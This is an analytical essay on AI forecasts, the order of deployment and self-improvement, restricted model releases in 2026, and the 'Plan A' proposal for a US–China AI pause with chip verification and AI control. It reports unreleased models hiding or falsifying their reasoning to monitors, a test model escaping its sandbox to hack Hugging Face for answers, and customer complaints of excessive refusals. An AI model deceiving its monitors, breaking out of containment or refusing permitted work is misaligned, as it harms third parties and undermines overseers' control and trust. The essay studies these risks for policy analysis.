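Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in national statistics.

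GATE, which starts from AI's abilities, gives far larger numbers. Even in Potlogea and Ho's cautious version, output grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. The executives were thinking about their own firms, where they had seen little change so far. Their forecast looks too low if models keep improving as they did in 2026, but GATE leaves out most of the delays executives deal with every day.

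Expertise in economics or AI has not helped much in predicting AI's effects on productivity. Before METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers, economists predicted that AI would make them 39% faster, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. AI made the programmers 19% slower, though even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, but any forecast that infers productivity directly from what AI can do could be wrong in the same way.

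Forecasts for particular jobs show how uneven the change could be. In February, a writer at Epoch AI gave AI an even chance of being able to publish a finished newsletter without help by mid-2028. Kokotajlo's latest median date for AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff is around the same time. If both are right, AI companies would have automated their programming while offices elsewhere were still automating their clerical work. But the newsletter forecast already looks slow given the progress of late 2026.

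### Predictions that fit so far

Christiano's claim that AI would make a great deal of money before it became overwhelmingly powerful has held up well. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast, 12-fold in a year, but it built on earlier revenue. His prediction about world output remains untested because this revenue is still comparatively tiny. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be less than 0.1% of world output.

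*AI 2027* was also close on revenue. By the end of September, Anthropic had nearly matched the $35 billion that the fictional company OpenBrain earns in 2026. The gap in youth employment is milder than the story's turmoil among junior programmers, and economists still disagree about how much of it AI caused.

The jobs figures don't fit Erdil and Barnett's order of events, in which AI displaces workers on a large scale before it dramatically speeds up research. By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic has already sped up, while executives elsewhere report no effect on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations slow the adoption of AI fits the figures on output and jobs much better, though it fits the heaviest users less well, since they increased their spending about ninefold in a year.

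One model's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions, which looks like an early sign of the abrupt change Paleka predicted for work outside AI research. Much of the index is design, video and 3D work, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects. Reed had argued that such abilities would come mainly from practice in real jobs. Few firms were likely to be giving AI this kind of work while it failed more than four times in five, so his argument looks weaker than it did in the summer, at least for work that ends in a file someone can inspect.

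Davidson expected AI's abilities to run well ahead of its use, and they have. A score of 41% on selected freelance projects can't show whether AI has reached his starting mark, the ability to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, because most cognitive work involves colleagues, customers or physical surroundings that the index leaves out. But if AI is close to that mark, it is adding far less than the $10 trillion a year he thought it could add at that point.

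## AI 2040 and restricted release: choosing the order by policy

AI companies and governments can change the order of events. They decide who may use each new model, and they could limit how much AI contributes to AI research.

OpenAI argued for putting deployment first in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It wanted people to use each more powerful system as it arrived, so that institutions could adapt and legislators could write rules while mistakes still did little harm. It also noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult.

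A later OpenAI statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, ties this policy to a view of how AI develops, the question on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. If AI smarter than humans arrives in a single jump, companies can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, companies make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

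The main objection is that selling AI also brings self-improvement nearer. Customers' money pays for the chips that research needs, and rivals can see from a successful product what is worth copying. By 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all its operating expenses, including research. OpenAI partly conceded the objection in 2023. It wrote that deployment might end up "accelerating an unsafe race" and that it would then change its plans significantly, but it didn't say how anyone would recognise that point.

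OpenAI's argument also works only if the public is using something close to the best model, because people can't adapt to a system they have never encountered.

### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, refusing to release it to the public until the company had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. The head of Anthropic's frontier red team told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software, and it could write the code to exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies.

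The public soon got access to a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Customers complained about how often the new models refused to help, and by September Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

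OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. This delay was also short, and by November the public could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some models never reach customers. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but its staff used heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos was over Claude Opus 4.6.

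By November some staff were discussing whether this should become the rule. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to release future frontier models, keep them for internal use only, or stop training new ones.

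OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

An incident at OpenAI earlier in the year supports Anthropic's point, because a model with no customers harmed another company, Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) recounts that the model was taking a very hard hacking test in a supposedly isolated environment. It used previously unknown software flaws to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI.

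### Research without customers

Keeping models internal would shorten or end the deployment period for the newest AI, but that AI could go on speeding up AI research because the core feedback loop runs inside the company. Outsiders would judge progress by products that were months or years out of date. Customers would no longer find the newest model's faults, and governments would have less reason to prepare for abilities they hadn't seen. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself in much the same way.

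The policy does have advantages. Criminals can't misuse a model without access to it, and rivals have a harder time copying it. A company that sells only older models may also earn less and so buy fewer chips. This last effect would be weak at first, because customers would keep paying for the older models until a competitor offered something better.

Competition makes it hard for one company to hold back for long. In late February 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

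Mills describes a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the leading companies and outsiders get products for business, science and mathematics. People would receive some of the benefits but couldn't examine the system that produced the products, so they would learn much less about how it fails.

### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says the world would be much better off if they saved those for last. In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a proposal for reversing the order. The group calls it "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

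Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the story's main conceit in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, including by cheating when that pays. Events then unfold roughly like this:

1. In 2027 and 2028 AI changes some professions much as it has already changed programming, and it becomes the main issue in the 2028 American election.
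2. The United States and China reach a deal. Each declares its computing infrastructure, and the world stops training new models while negotiators settle the rules. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes this first pause as temporary.
3. In the early 2030s private companies resume training in monitored data centres. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both countries raise it at the same pace. People everywhere can use the results.
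4. In the mid-2030s development stops at AI that matches the top human experts in every profession. Companies deploy millions and then billions of copies, many of them to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that these systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The pause in the fourth stage can last indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short, because AI developers will probably have to stop several times and restart some training runs. Safe methods may also be slower. For example, AI that reasons in readable text might be five times less efficient than AI that reasons in strings of numbers, and a company in a close race couldn't give up that much efficiency.

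Alexander explains why the plan doesn't wait much longer than a decade. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did so in 2026. A secret project could eventually catch up, and better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI possible on hardware small enough to hide. Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

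### How the two countries would check each other

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres obey the rules and that nobody is hiding others. The plan starts with the supply of new chips, since only a few companies can design or make them. Both governments would tell those companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to their factories. Sales records and the high power use of large data centres would then help the governments find chips already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips.

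All these chips would go into data centres open to inspectors from the other country. Centres that serve customers would keep customer data private, while those that train new models would publish their activity, including training methods and safety techniques, so that rival companies could catch up and independent researchers could look for faults. 80,000 Hours estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost several billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

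If the agreement fails, both sides are supposed to return to the computing power they had before it. Otherwise they would race with far more chips than they started with. To enforce this, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. For instance, America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

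### Growth and employment under the plan

Plan A slows the improvement of AI, but the economy still grows faster than ever. An AI that matches human experts adds to the workforce, and companies could double the number of these AI workers once or twice a year by making more chips and robots. At first the AI workers do only desk jobs and are a small part of the economy. Once they outnumber people and can also do physical work, the economy grows about as fast as their numbers do.

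In the story, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then limit it to one doubling a year by selling a restricted number of permits for computing power and robots. World output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

This path would pass Christiano's test because output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year. Three years of 3% growth followed by one year of 85% growth would be enough to double output, and the limit on growth would prevent a one-year doubling from coming first.

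People who lose their jobs live on a "citizens' dividend" funded by the permits. Alexander puts it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for collapsing prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, but output can grow only fourfold in that time if the limit already applies. The rest must come from a larger share of output going into the dividend or from the price adjustment, so the $1.6 million figure is a poor guide to what people could buy.

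Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, doubts the growth figures altogether. He argues that the plan moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of normal business. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that he doesn't engage with its detailed reasoning, and suggests that he expects less capable AI than it does. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but Krier's point about adoption holds even for very capable AI. If he is right, the 2030s could still be a long deployment period, but with much less growth to pay for the dividend.

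He also objects to limiting AI's capability as a way of spreading it, which he compares to using rent control to increase the supply of housing. The AI Futures Project answers that expert-level AI would spread quickly enough without further progress, and that it wants companies to have less incentive to invent new algorithms. Once an algorithm has been invented, nobody can make the world forget it, and a secret project could use it. That risk is a good reason to limit capability, but it doesn't show that a limit would make hospitals and schools adopt AI any sooner.

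### Would the agreement hold?

Alexander calls the agreement trustless, meaning that each country would be safe even if the other cheated as much as it could. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet and some core work hasn't started. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years.

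The AI Futures Project calculates that a project cheating with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. Such a project could go faster by reading everything the legal projects publish, so the plan limits new algorithms and also bans companies from publishing finished models.

Friedman also objects that verification can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. The AI Futures Project replies that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. This explains why China might sign, but not why an American president who believed the United States was winning would keep to the deal in 2034.

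The plan also gives little detail on ordinary disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 with AI that learns on the job, an ability Steven Byrnes thinks language models lack. Governments must decide whether to allow more of this research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying data centres. Kokotajlo imagines something less formal than a treaty, more like the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. But those allies had a common enemy, and their alliance broke up soon after they defeated it.

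Destroying the new chips also becomes a less plausible remedy over time. If computing power doubles every year for seven years after the deal, less than 1% of it will predate the deal. Going back to the pre-deal level in 2036 would shut down an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. The threat of destroying the chips might still deter cheating, but people could no longer undo the deployment without disaster. Christiano worried about the same kind of dependence on AI in 2019.

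### Losing control during the deployment

Plan A puts huge numbers of expert-level AI systems to work before anyone has proved them safe, and Kokotajlo expects the first ones to be misaligned. Until they are proved safe, the plan relies on *AI control*, which means stopping AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Models from different companies monitor one another, and people train other AIs to try to evade the monitoring. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

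Kokotajlo thinks that with several years to experiment, researchers could produce AI that is honest in every situation they know how to test. He admits that it might behave differently in a new one. He would then have this AI search for a more reliable solution, perhaps a new design that researchers can prove things about.

In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reader objected that years of expert-level AI would lead to superintelligence long before 2040. Someone replied that regulators would see any attempt to build it on legal chips, and that a secret project would struggle to stay hidden and to use the legal expert-level AI. This is a better answer to the worry that someone will deliberately build superintelligence than to the worry that an approved project will produce AI that is more capable than expected.

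AI control is also better at stopping an escape than at limiting influence. An AI can stay in its data centre and still design factories and advise voters. The plan even depends on such advice, in the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will persuade the public to adopt good policies. It proposes a heavy tax on AI persuasion, but the response to Krier admits reservations about this solution.

The long deployment could also cause the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kokotajlo shares their worry about states that no longer need their citizens, and under Plan A most Americans would live on a state dividend. He expects power to stay spread out because many AI companies would compete and the public would know how they train their models. Krier thinks the plan gives the state too much power. The AI Futures Project answers that the president can already take over an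 AI company or block its exports, and that publishing the evidence would make such powers harder to abuse. But a government can ignore public evidence more easily when it no longer needs its citizens' work.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this risk to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. AI 2040 gives something like the plan a 5 to 20% chance of happening, so by these figures the chance that the world adopts it and avoids catastrophe is about 4 to 17%.

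### Slowing down without a full agreement

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese AI progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

One of his suggested rules would directly affect the order of events by requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. If a company now uses half its chips for research, the rule would cut its research computing power by 60%. But if its total computing power kept growing three- to fourfold a year, its research computing power would return to the old level within eight to ten months. The rule would slow research for longer only if the research share kept falling. A company could also comply by serving customers with old models, so regulators would need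 a separate rule about which models it could keep to itself.

AI companies have also called for limits. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow or pause AI development. The option would let a company or country stop without handing the lead to a rival that carried on in secret, but it wouldn't commit anyone to a pause. In August Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models wasn't necessary if its safeguards were followed. A month later its alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

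These proposals may come too late to change the order. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate it has about an even chance of arriving before the president elected in November 2028 takes office. If the monitoring technology takes one to two years to develop, work on it would have to begin by the end of 2027 at the latest for it to be ready by the end of 2028.
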